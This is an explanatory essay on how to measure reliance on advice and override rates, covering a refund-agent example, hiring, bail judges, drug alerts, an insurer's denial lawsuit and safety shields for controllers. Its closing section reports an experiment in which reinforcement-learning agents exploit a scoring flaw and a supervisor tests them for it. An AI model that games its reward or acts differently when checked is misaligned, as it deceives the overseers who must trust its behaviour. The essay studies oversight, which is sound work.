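Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures for data of this kind. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the decider takes the advice, out of those where the advice is right and the decider's first choice is wrong. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which the decider sticks to the first choice, out of those where the first choice is right and the advice is wrong. For the refund agent:

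relative AI reliance = 210 / 265 = 79%

relative self-reliance = 25 / 85 = 29%

The names come from experiments in which an AI advises and a person decides. Here the agent decides and the reviewer advises, so the agent's "AI reliance" is its reliance on the reviewer. The roles switch when a person reviews an AI's proposals. For example, a radiologist might read a scan alone, then see the AI's finding and make the final diagnosis. The radiologist is then the decider and the AI is the adviser. If the radiologist rightly keeps the first reading and overrides the AI, that counts towards relative self-reliance, and also as a correction because the AI is the base policy.

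Both measures exclude cases where the decider's first choice matches the advice, because those cases don't show whether the decider relied on the advice.

Reporting both measures can reveal an effect that would not show up in a single figure. Schemmer and colleagues ran an experiment with 200 participants, some of whom saw an explanation of the AI's advice. According to a summary by Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, the explanations made people more likely to accept correct advice, but no better at rejecting wrong advice. Casolin and colleagues found no improvement on either measure in their own experiment with 274 participants. Explanations that included examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the AI easier to understand.

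The two measures don't show how much each kind of mistake matters, because they leave out how often the adviser and the decider are right. Putting the counts back in gives the gain from the reviewer:

gain = 265 × relative AI reliance − 85 × (1 − relative self-reliance)

150 = 210 − 60

Each percentage point of relative AI reliance adds 2.65 claims to the net gain, while a point of relative self-reliance adds only 0.85. Although the agent's self-reliance was only 29%, it would have done better with none, because the reviewer is right so much more often. Following every piece of advice would have gained 265 claims and lost 85, for a net gain of 180 instead of 150.

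The agent chooses somewhat better than chance. Following 300 of the 400 pieces of advice at random would gain an expected 135 claims, 15 fewer than the agent gained. But it followed the reviewer on 79% of the claims where only the reviewer was right and on 71% of those where only the agent was right. That difference is too small to justify letting it reject a quarter of the advice.

### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

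The refund agent seems to follow advice both too much and too little. It accepted most of the wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance, yet it would have done better if it had followed all the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out the same contradiction in published research. When a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, the person has apparently relied on it too little. But researchers often trace the loss mainly to the person accepting the AI's wrong answers.

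These measures are a problem partly because they judge each choice in hindsight. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes "outcome-graded" reliance, which is appropriate if the advice turns out to be right, from "strategy-graded" reliance, which is appropriate if the adviser could be expected to do better than the decision-maker. A patient who accepts a rare wrong diagnosis from a doctor with an excellent record has over-relied by the first standard but not by the second.

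Guo and colleagues build on the second standard. Their *reliance level* is the adoption rate treated as a probability, 75% in the refund example. They then compare four scores, which can be in points, money or claims settled correctly:

- The *rational baseline*, R₀, is the better of two simple policies, always following the adviser and never doing so.
- The *rational benchmark*, R, is the best expected score for someone who chooses case by case between the advice and the first choice, using all the information available.
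- The *mis-reliant rational benchmark*, Rᵐ, is the best expected score for someone who chooses equally well but has to follow the advice exactly as often as the real decider did.
- The *behavioural performance*, B, is the score that the real decider achieved.

The difference between R and R₀ is the most that case-by-case judgment can add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

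reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

*Reliance loss* comes from following advice too often or too rarely. *Discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases.

For the refund agent, B is a gain of 150 claims and R₀ is 180. The benchmark depends on what the agent could have known. Suppose 300 of the disagreements are about damaged goods, where always following the reviewer would gain 190 claims, and the other 100 are about late claims, where always following it would lose 10. If nothing else separates good advice from bad, the best plan is to follow the reviewer only on damaged goods, so R is 190. This plan follows 75% of the advice, the same share the agent followed, so Rᵐ is also 190 and the reliance loss is zero.

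The discrimination loss is (190 − 150) / (190 − 180), or 4. Always following the reviewer would have gained 180 claims, and good judgment about when to follow could have raised that to 190. The agent gained only 150. By contrast, an agent that followed the advice on only 100 randomly chosen damaged-goods claims would gain about 63 claims on average, and its shortfall of 127 from the possible 190 would all be reliance loss.

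An agent with perfect hindsight would follow the reviewer on exactly the claims where only the reviewer was right, which would make the benchmark 265. No real agent has that knowledge. Guo and colleagues face this difficulty in experiments where every case is different, such as those that use long texts. They get an upper estimate of the benchmark by assuming the rational decider knew the observed answers, and a lower estimate by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group. In the refund example, the two methods give very different discrimination losses, but both give a reliance loss of zero.

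They apply the framework to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants saw the AI's answer with no explanation, with an explanation of its top answer, with explanations of its top two, or with a mixture that depended on its confidence. In all four conditions, participants did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations didn't improve their performance further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much.

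Guo and colleagues confirm that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but find that this lowered their scores very little. Discrimination loss was large and made up nearly all of the gap between their scores and the benchmark. The result held under the stricter estimate of the benchmark. Participants therefore needed help recognising the questions on which the AI was likely to be wrong, and telling them to trust it less would have done little good.

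Reliance loss and discrimination loss call for different remedies. Someone who follows advice too rarely may need to know how accurate the adviser is, or how inaccurate they are themselves. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own performance on logic questions relied too little on an AI. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate, but those who had underestimated themselves then relied on the AI less appropriately and did worse. Guo and colleagues expect that attempts to reduce either loss will usually affect the other.

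Their framework assumes that the final decision is either the first choice or the advice, so it doesn't cover an agent that responds to advice by choosing a third option.

### What researchers report

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. Of these, 16 reported the accuracy of the final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance, 10 reported relative AI reliance and 9 reported relative self-reliance. Eight reported the *agreement fraction*, which is the share of final decisions that match the advice, and eight reported the switch fraction. Neither fraction accounts for whether the advice was right.

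The review left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so its counts understate how often researchers stop there. Even among the 22, the same word can stand for different calculations. The review's appendix defines over-reliance as the number of right first choices that people changed to wrong ones, divided by all disagreements. Dividing instead by the disagreements in which only the first choice was right gives a much higher figure, as the refund agent's results show:

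| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 1,900 / 2,000 | 95% |
| Switch fraction | 300 / 400 | 75% |
| Accuracy on disagreements | 235 / 400 | 59% |
| Over-reliance, out of all disagreements | 60 / 400 | 15% |
| Over-reliance, out of those where only the first choice was right | 60 / 85 | 71% |
| Gain in accuracy over all claims | 150 / 10,000 | 1.5 points |

The agreement fraction is high mainly because the agent and the reviewer already agreed on 1,600 claims. The 59% accuracy on disagreements is an improvement on the agent's first choices, which were right on only 21% of those claims. Either the agreement fraction or the 59% alone could easily mislead a reader about how well the agent uses advice.

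Twenty of the 22 experiments asked people for a first decision before showing the advice, and 20 used crowd workers or other lay people. This design makes the measures easy to calculate but provides little evidence about professionals at work, who often see the AI's answer first. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning.

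### When a reviewer almost never overrides

Another shop has an employee review all 10,000 decisions of its own refund agent before they take effect. The employee overrides 20 of them, or 0.2%, and is right each time. Perhaps the agent made only 25 mistakes and the employee caught most of them. Or perhaps it made 1,000 mistakes, and the employee approved nearly everything without reading it. The override rate is a mixture of two things:

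override rate = error rate × share of errors overridden + (1 − error rate) × share of right actions overridden

If the employee never overrides a right action, the override rate is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the employee overrides. That is 0.25% × 80% = 0.2% for the accurate agent with the attentive employee, and 10% × 2% = 0.2% for the poor agent with the inattentive one.

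Even an attentive employee can miss most errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that AI systems make errors at rates and in patterns that reviewing their outputs doesn't detect. A refund decision may look sensible to someone who can't see that the agent misread the delivery date. Or the employee may notice a mistake and let it pass because overriding takes time and the shop rewards speed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes the oversight principle that overriding should not hurt an employee's career. Training employees to be more vigilant wouldn't solve either problem.

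#### Planting errors

The shop can test how many errors the employee catches by putting 100 decisions it knows to be wrong into the queue and counting how many the employee overrides. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was a test of this kind.

The result can also be used to estimate how many mistakes the agent made. If the employee catches 80 of the 100 planted errors, the 20 ordinary overrides are about 80% of the agent's mistakes, so the estimated total is about 25 (20 / 0.8). If the employee catches only two, the estimate rises to about 1,000 (20 / 0.02), of which 980 reached customers. The second estimate is very rough. With two catches out of 100, the true catch rate could plausibly be anything from 0.2% to 7%, although even at 7% the employee would miss more than nine errors in ten.

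The shop also has to include some decisions it knows are right and count how many of them the employee rejects. Otherwise, an employee who rejected everything would look like an excellent reviewer, because they would catch every planted error.

The calculation assumes that planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones, but they may be easier. To check this, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article on AI in software security, proposes dividing the share of the system's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors the same reviewer misses. A ratio of 1 means the reviewer is equally good at catching both, and a higher ratio means the reviewer and the system tend to have the same blind spots. If the employee misses 20% of the planted errors but 60% of the agent's own, the ratio is 3, and the 20 overrides point to about 50 mistakes instead of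 25.

Ghanem expects high ratios when a model reviews the work of a similar model, because the two learned from much of the same data. The article is conceptual and includes no experiment on reviewers. To calculate the ratio, the shop also needs a collection of the agent's real mistakes, found by some means other than the employee's overrides.

Planting errors can change the behaviour the shop wants to measure. Reviewers who know some decisions are tests may read more carefully, and Ghanem recommends regular planted errors partly for this reason. The catch rate then applies to review with planted errors, and may drop when the shop stops planting them. Reviewers can also learn to recognise the tests, so the shop has to keep replacing them. It must also make sure no planted decision reaches a customer.

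#### Asking for a judgment first

The shop can instead have the employee decide some claims before seeing what the agent decided. Suppose the employee does this for a random sample of 500 claims and reaches a different decision from the agent on 55 of them. After seeing the agent's decisions, the employee accepts 54 of those 55 and overrides one. The override rate in the sample is still 0.2%, but the shop now knows that the employee initially disagreed with the agent on 11% of claims and almost always deferred. If the employee had initially disagreed on only two claims, the low override rate would have reflected agreement with the agent.

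Deferring to the agent may be correct, so the shop has to check who was right on the 55 claims before it can calculate the employee's relative AI reliance and self-reliance. The employee and the agent may also agree and both be wrong because they misunderstood the same rule.

Having reviewers decide before they see the agent's answer takes about as long as doing the job without the agent, so few organisations could require it for every decision. It is also impractical when the agent's output is long, such as a large computer program. Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real workflows have no independent human decision before the AI's, and that people who commit to a first answer may become reluctant to change it. The test can therefore make reviewers look more independent than they usually are.

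Another of Guo and colleagues' reanalyses suggests that it does matter whether people see an algorithm's prediction before or after making their own. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the algorithm's prediction straight away, and others made their own first. In Guo and colleagues' main analysis, those who judged first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss, which means that how often they followed the algorithm was closer to the right rate, but they were no better at choosing when to follow it.

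#### Comparing overrides with errors

The most direct test is to measure how often the agent is wrong. The shop draws 500 approved claims at random and has a specialist work out the right answer to each. If the specialist finds 49 mistakes, about 980 of the 9,980 approved decisions are probably wrong, and the employee's 20 overrides caught about 2% of the agent's errors. The shop has to check approvals because all 20 overrides were correct, so checking those alone would not have revealed the errors the employee missed.

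Ghanem uses this comparison as a sign of failed oversight, and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing". That is too strict for small samples. If an agent is wrong once in a thousand actions and a reviewer has seen 500 of them, there is a 61% chance that none was wrong. The reviewer would have to see about 3,000 actions before that chance fell to 5%.

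An override rate that matches the agent's error rate doesn't show that the overrides improved decisions. If an agent were wrong on 10% of 10,000 decisions and an employee overrode 10% at random, the employee would replace about 900 right decisions with wrong ones and correct at most 100 wrong ones. Accuracy would fall from 90% to 82% or less.

The measured error rate also has to apply to the decisions the employee reviewed. A rate from tests before launch may be out of date once customers start making new kinds of claims, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that no test can list everything a flexible agent might do. The specialist may miss the same errors as the employee without more time or better information. For a refund claim, that could mean calling the courier to find out when the kettle arrived. For some decisions, such as whether to hire someone, we may never learn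 the right answer.

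## Override rates in hiring, courts, medicine and insurance

When there is no right answer to check against, researchers judge overrides by later outcomes, such as how long a new employee stayed or whether a released defendant came back to court. But they have outcomes for only some of the decisions. An employer, for example, never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

### Hiring

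*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from best to worst. The firms encouraged managers to consider the ratings but let them hire whom they liked. In effect, the test's ranking was the base policy and the manager was the supervisor.

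Hoffman and colleagues measured the quality of hires mainly by how long people stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms because half of the employees who left did so within 99 days, after weeks of paid training. People hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 25% longer, so the test's colours contained useful information.

Counting how many yellows and reds each manager hired would be unfair to managers who had few greens to choose from. Hoffman and colleagues instead count an *exception* each time a manager hires someone ahead of a better-scoring applicant who goes without a job. Hiring one yellow while ten greens miss out counts as ten exceptions. The *exception rate* divides the total by the most exceptions the manager could have made with the same applicants and the same number of jobs:

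exception rate = exceptions made / most exceptions possible

Suppose two managers each hire two greens and two yellows. The first manager has 20 green and 20 yellow applicants. Each yellow is hired ahead of the 18 greens who weren't hired, which makes 36 exceptions. The maximum is 80, if all four hires had been yellows, so the exception rate is 45%. The second manager has 20 yellow applicants but only three greens, and leaves one green without a job. That makes two exceptions out of a possible 12, or 17%. Both managers gave half of their jobs to yellows, but the second had to hire at least one yellow because there were only three greens for four jobs.

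The firms' 445 managers made 91,000 hires with the test, and the exception rate averaged 22% across applicant pools. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location who had similar applicants. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (roughly 10 percentage points) hired employees who stayed about 6% less time.

Managers could have a high exception rate because they learn something useful in interviews or because they are biased or overconfident. If useful information were the only cause, the managers who made the most exceptions should have made the best hires. Their hires were worse, which suggests that many of the exceptions were mistakes.

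A second comparison supports this. Greens who were passed over for a yellow and hired at the same workplace in a later month stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, although that estimate is imprecise. The gap was clearer when the manager had first hired a red. Greens hired later stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows about 12% longer. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign, at the six firms with data on output per hour, that managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster.

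The main weakness is that the data don't include job offers. A manager who hires a yellow after every green has declined the job appears to have made exceptions. These false exceptions could coincide with shorter job stays where greens have better options elsewhere. The result holds in applicant pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where false exceptions are less likely but still possible. The result is also an average, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that limiting discretion could backfire with managers who know something the test doesn't measure.

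### Courts

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge saw a risk score, a recommendation to release or detain, and some details that the score left out, such as a pretrial officer's concerns. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release.

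The law in this city tells bail judges to consider only the risk of *misconduct*, meaning a missed court date or a new offence (measured by a new arrest). The court can observe whether someone released against the recommendation commits misconduct, but not what someone detained against it would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues therefore first assumed that none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, and then that all of them would have. Between these extremes, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

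Judges may also override the algorithm because they want to release more or fewer people than its designers did, even if they agree with how it ranks defendants by risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, they estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

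The judge will have detained some of those low-scoring defendants, so their outcomes are missing. To estimate the misconduct rate if everyone were released, Angelova and colleagues compare judges, who see similar defendants because the court assigns judges to cases almost at random within each shift. For example, among defendants with scores below some cut-off, judges who release 80% might see misconduct by 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% might see 13%. Extending the line through these two points to a 100% release rate gives 14%, the estimate for the whole group. Angelova and colleagues repeat this for a range of cut-offs. Many judges release nearly everyone with a low score, so the lines don't have to extend far.

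At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. An estimated 69% (standard error 14 points) did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the defendants the judges released and an estimated 14.7% among all defendants. The defendants they jailed were therefore, if anything, less risky than those they released, although a gap that small could be chance.

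The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to rank them, so Angelova and colleagues split the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. Misconduct was 1.5 points lower under the stronger judges' decisions than under the algorithm's, and 3.5 points higher under the weaker judges'. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. The gap in misconduct resembles discrimination loss because the weaker judges overrode in the wrong cases rather than too often.

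The groups seem to differ in how they used information that wasn't in the score. Weaker judges were much less likely to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more likely to release people whom the pretrial officer had flagged as a threat to others or for similar reasons, although these flags are better predictors. They also overreacted to hearings for defendants arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. After such a hearing, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate didn't fall. Stronger judges also set money bail less often and more often attached conditions such as drug treatment. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and it doesn't prove that any of these habits caused the difference in results.

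The main finding depends on the extended lines and on the assumption that only misconduct matters. With a more cautious treatment of the missing outcomes, at least 87% of judges still fall below the algorithm. Counting only misconduct is reasonable for bail in this city, but it wouldn't be for sentencing, where judges may weigh several aims. The method also assesses each judge's decisions as a whole, so it can't identify which overrides were mistakes.

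Override rates can change with little effect on outcomes. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain, and went back to their usual behavior soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Someone who saw only the falling override rate might have concluded that the judges were making better use of the algorithm.

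### Medicine

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about possible problems, such as two drugs that interact badly. The doctor can change the prescription or dismiss the alert, which hospitals call an override. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

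This figure is not comparable with the bail judges' 18%, because the judges received a recommendation in every case, while doctors see an alert only when the software detects a problem. If 5% of prescriptions triggered an alert and doctors overrode 80% of the alerts, the overrides would affect only 4% of prescriptions.

An override rate of 80% could mean that the alerts are poor or that doctors are ignoring good ones. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Suppose a hospital's doctors override 800 of 1,000 alerts. If 3.2% of those overrides were inappropriate, about 26 were mistakes, and the hospital should fix its alerts because the other 774 interrupted doctors who were right to carry on. If 90% were inappropriate, the doctors dismissed 720 warnings that they should have acted on, and the hospital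 should find out why.

Some alerts are wrong. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, two pharmacists checked 647 alerts, nearly all high-severity, and judged the content of 17.3% inappropriate. In 28 cases, the software warned against combining a drug that can raise potassium levels with a product that contained very little potassium.

Other alerts make sense in general but not for the particular patient. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* looks for such alerts by checking whether the patient has had the drug before. If an earlier dose caused no reaction, the doctor was probably right to override the allergy alert. Hospitals can use this check to assess some overrides from their existing records, without asking an expert to review each one.

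The override rate also depends on how forceful the alerts are. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that at a specialist hospital with three alert levels, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they applied to, warnings 54.2%, and reminders 1.0%. The combined figure, 33%, isn't close to the figure for any level. If the hospital turned some of its warnings into reminders, its override rate would probably rise even if its doctors were no more careless.

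Software can be useful even if doctors override most of its alerts. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of patient-safety research, reports that prescribing software with medication alerts is associated with fewer medication errors, even though doctors often override the alerts. The few alerts that doctors act on may prevent enough errors to justify the interruptions.

Most of this evidence doesn't include what happened to patients. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed clinical outcomes. The reasons doctors type when they dismiss an alert don't help much either. A common one is "Will monitor", which could come from a doctor who has thought about the risk or one who wants the alert to go away.

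### Insurance

A lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth presents a reversal rate as an error rate. UnitedHealth has used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients will need care after they leave hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private health plans mainly for older people. In *Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2023), the estates of two patients allege that UnitedHealth used the tool to override doctors and wrongly deny care, despite knowing the tool had "a 90% error rate". According to BenefitsPRO (2023), the figure comes from appeals to federal administrative law judges, who reversed about 90% of the denials that patients brought to them.

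Healthcare Dive cites an analysis by KFF, a health policy research organisation, which found that members appealed only 0.2% of denials in 2021. That figure isn't specific to nH Predict, but if it applied, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18. Nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980, so the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 18 to 9,998.

The appeals can't narrow this down unless we know who appeals. Patients are presumably more likely to appeal if the denial was clearly wrong. Assuming that judges always reach the right answer, the relationship is:

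odds of error among appealed denials = odds of error among all denials × how many times likelier patients are to appeal a wrong denial than a right one

With 18 wrong denials and 2 right ones, the odds among the appeals are 9 to 1. Very different error rates could produce them:

| How many times likelier patients are to appeal a wrong denial | Wrong denials out of 10,000 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
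| 1 (equally likely) | 9,000 | 90% |
| 9 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 81 | 1,000 | 10% |

The 90% reversal rate is a good estimate of the error rate only if patients are equally likely to appeal correct and incorrect denials. The true error rate could be higher than 90% if the patients with the strongest cases were too ill to appeal. If independent clinicians reviewed a random sample of all denials, the estimate would not depend on which patients appealed.

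Even an accurate error rate for denials wouldn't be the tool's error rate, because it leaves out the cases UnitedHealth agreed to pay. A judge may also reverse a denial because of evidence that wasn't available when the insurer decided. ACSH's *The AIgorithm That Said No* points out that reversal rates on appeal don't correspond directly to a model's statistical error rates. Still, an insurer that loses nine out of ten appeals has probably refused care to many people who were entitled to it, which is a good reason to check the denials that nobody appealed.

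UnitedHealth says the lawsuit has no merit. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the company describes nH Predict as merely "a guide" for decisions and asked the court to dismiss the case because the patients had not completed their appeals. If the tool is only a guide, clinicians should sometimes depart from its estimates, and one could measure how often they did. But InsuranceNewsNet also cites a report by the news site STAT that managers set employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool projected. Employees with that goal would rarely override the tool, even if they thought its estimates were wrong.

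The court let the case go ahead, and in March 2026 it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal documents about how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgment. The order doesn't decide who is right, as HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) notes. In August, the plaintiffs asked the court to reject a new defence that UnitedHealth raised more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). The case was still going on in late September, according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026).

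The case may never establish how often nH Predict is wrong. The dispute over the documents was about whether UnitedHealth had kept a promise in its plan materials that clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*). The court could find that UnitedHealth broke that promise even if most of the tool's estimates were accurate.

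## Intervention rates of safety shields and human takeovers

A *safety shield* overrides a controller by rule, rather than case by case as a judge or doctor would. It checks each action the controller proposes, allows it if it belongs to a permitted set, and otherwise replaces it with an action from that set. For example, if a self-driving car's controller proposes a steering angle that would take the car into a roadworks barrier, the shield substitutes the nearest angle that keeps the car clear.

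A shield's *intervention rate* is the share of steps at which it replaces the proposed action. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, define it as an expected value:

intervention rate = E[1(π(x) ∉ C(x))], with x drawn from the states the shielded policy visits

Here x is a state, such as the car's position and speed. In that state, the base policy proposes the action π(x), and the shield permits the actions in the set C(x). The term 1(…) is 1 if π(x) is outside C(x) and 0 otherwise. Because the shield checks every proposal, its intervention rate is also its override rate.

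The choice of states matters because each replacement affects where the system goes next. Suppose a robot is driving along a corridor, 50 cm from the wall, and its policy moves it 1 cm closer to the wall at every step. The shield forbids any move that would bring the robot closer than 20 cm. If the shield replaces the forbidden move with driving straight ahead, the robot stays at 20 cm and the policy proposes the same move at the next step. Over 1,000 steps, the shield intervenes 970 times, a rate of 97%. If it instead steers the robot back to 50 cm in a single step, the robot drifts for another 30 steps before the next intervention, and the rate is about 3%, even though the policy and the permitted set are the same. Testing the policy only on recordings of a robot that kept 50 cm from the wall would give a rate of 0%.

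Replacements can also take a policy into situations it hasn't learned to handle. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) notes that a safety filter (another name for a shield) can push a robot trained on demonstrations away from the behaviour it was shown. If the policy's proposals then get worse, the shield will intervene more. The intervention rate also leaves out indirect effects. A robot may act differently for the next hundred steps because an intervention left it in a different place, even if the shield lets every proposal in those steps through.

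### Why a shield intervenes often

A high intervention rate can mean that the policy proposes dangerous actions or that the shield forbids safe ones. It can also mean that the shield relies on wrong assumptions about the machine or its surroundings, for instance because the brakes have changed since engineers designed the shield.

Stolz and colleagues studied such changes with a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting any of ten round obstacles. The shield keeps the distance to each obstacle greater than the braking distance, which is mass × speed² / (2 × braking force). The researchers trained five controllers with a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2, then changed the vehicle's mass, braking force and acceleration. At a speed of 2, the original vehicle needs a distance of 1 to stop. With a braking force of 0.5 it needs 4, but a shield that nobody has updated still uses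 1.

The outdated shield led to collisions, mainly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy. Updating its assumptions eliminated the collisions. With weak brakes, the corrected shield intervened more often, so the outdated one had intervened too rarely. The opposite mismatch, such as brakes that are better than assumed, would make the shield needlessly strict.

Stolz and colleagues also tested whether engineers could use a high intervention rate to detect when a controller and its shield no longer fit together after a change, and found it unreliable. When the vehicle was lighter or could accelerate harder, the rate rose even though the vehicle reached its goal about as often as before or more often. A threshold on the median reward per run identified most of the settings in which performance had declined. Since a controller can also earn reward in unintended ways, they recommend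 combining several measures. They check the shield itself without counting interventions, by comparing its assumed mass and forces with the vehicle's actual ones.

### Necessary and unnecessary interventions

One way to tell whether a shield is too strict is to work out what would have happened without each intervention. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, call an intervention necessary if it prevents a violation of the safety rules, and unnecessary if no violation would have happened anyway. This is easier to determine in a simulator, where one can replay the same situation without the shield.

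One study compared its own shield, Aegis, with an earlier design called VRL on eight simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and keeping a car on the road. Each task had 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. An average of 7.9% of runs broke a safety rule without a shield, and none did with either shield. Aegis achieved this with fewer interventions, averaging 313 per task to VRL's 473, and a larger share of its interventions were necessary.

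Both shields intervened rarely, about once in 16,000 steps for Aegis and once in 10,600 for VRL. The averages depend heavily on one version of the cart-and-pole task, which accounts for over 60% of the total difference. Aegis cut interventions on that task from 1,941 to 1,133. For a line of four cars keeping their distance, the numbers were 17 and 18.

The Aegis shield steps in when the policy's command differs by more than a threshold from that of a simple controller that Shi and colleagues have verified to be safe. They search for a threshold low enough to eliminate violations but high enough to avoid as many unnecessary interventions as possible. When they used random thresholds instead, the average number of interventions rose to 642 and 11.7% of runs broke a safety rule, which is worse than having no shield.

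The number of necessary interventions can differ from the number of accidents without a shield, because an intervention puts the system on a new path with its own dangers. Interventions also slowed the policies, which took an average of 23.6 steps to reach a steady state with Aegis and 13.3 on their own.

### Which rule blocked the action

Many shields enforce several rules, and a total intervention rate combines the interventions triggered by all of them. In *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, Mguni, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to give insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Their shield has a budget rule, which blocks insulin once the controller has used its 40 interventions for the day. It also has a glucose rule, which blocks insulin if the patient's blood sugar is predicted to fall too low within the next half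 hour or if too much long-acting insulin would build up.

The table compares the paper's own method, MINT, with two alternatives. The "single-policy" controller sets both types of insulin at once, whereas MINT first decides whether to act and which type to use. The "penalty-trained" controller loses reward during training for proposing too many interventions. "Time in range" is the share of the day that the patient's blood sugar is at a healthy level.

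| Controller | Steps blocked, total | Blocked by budget rule | Blocked by glucose rule | Time in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINT | 81.2% | 13.7% | 67.5% | 90.9% |
| Single-policy | 74.8% | 50.6% | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Penalty-trained | 2.9% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 11.1% |

(Both rules can block the same step, so the two columns can add up to more than the total.)

The separate blocking rates are more informative than the total. The penalty-trained controller had the lowest total because it gave hardly any insulin, and the patient's blood sugar stayed far too high. The single-policy controller kept proposing insulin after its budget had run out, so it hadn't learned when to hold back. MINT had the highest total but rarely did this, and most of its blocked proposals would have exceeded the limit on long-acting insulin.

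Mguni and colleagues say MINT is designed to work up to that limit. Even so, the shield blocked MINT's insulin as unsafe on two thirds of steps, so MINT might well overdose the patient if the shield failed. The results come from one virtual patient with one pattern of meals.

### Policies that learn under a shield

A policy trained with a supervisor can learn to avoid overrides, ignore them, or come to depend on them. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the outcome depends on the learning algorithm.

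In one experiment, an agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. Completing the task properly earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the scoring earns 1 point in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor first tests how the agent's policy would behave in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. The environment reverses the agent's choice 10% of the time so that the agent experiences both options.

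The table gives the policies that three algorithms learned, with an honest policy for comparison. The last two columns follow from the rules of the game.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Runs aborted by the supervisor | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | 90% | −2.6 |
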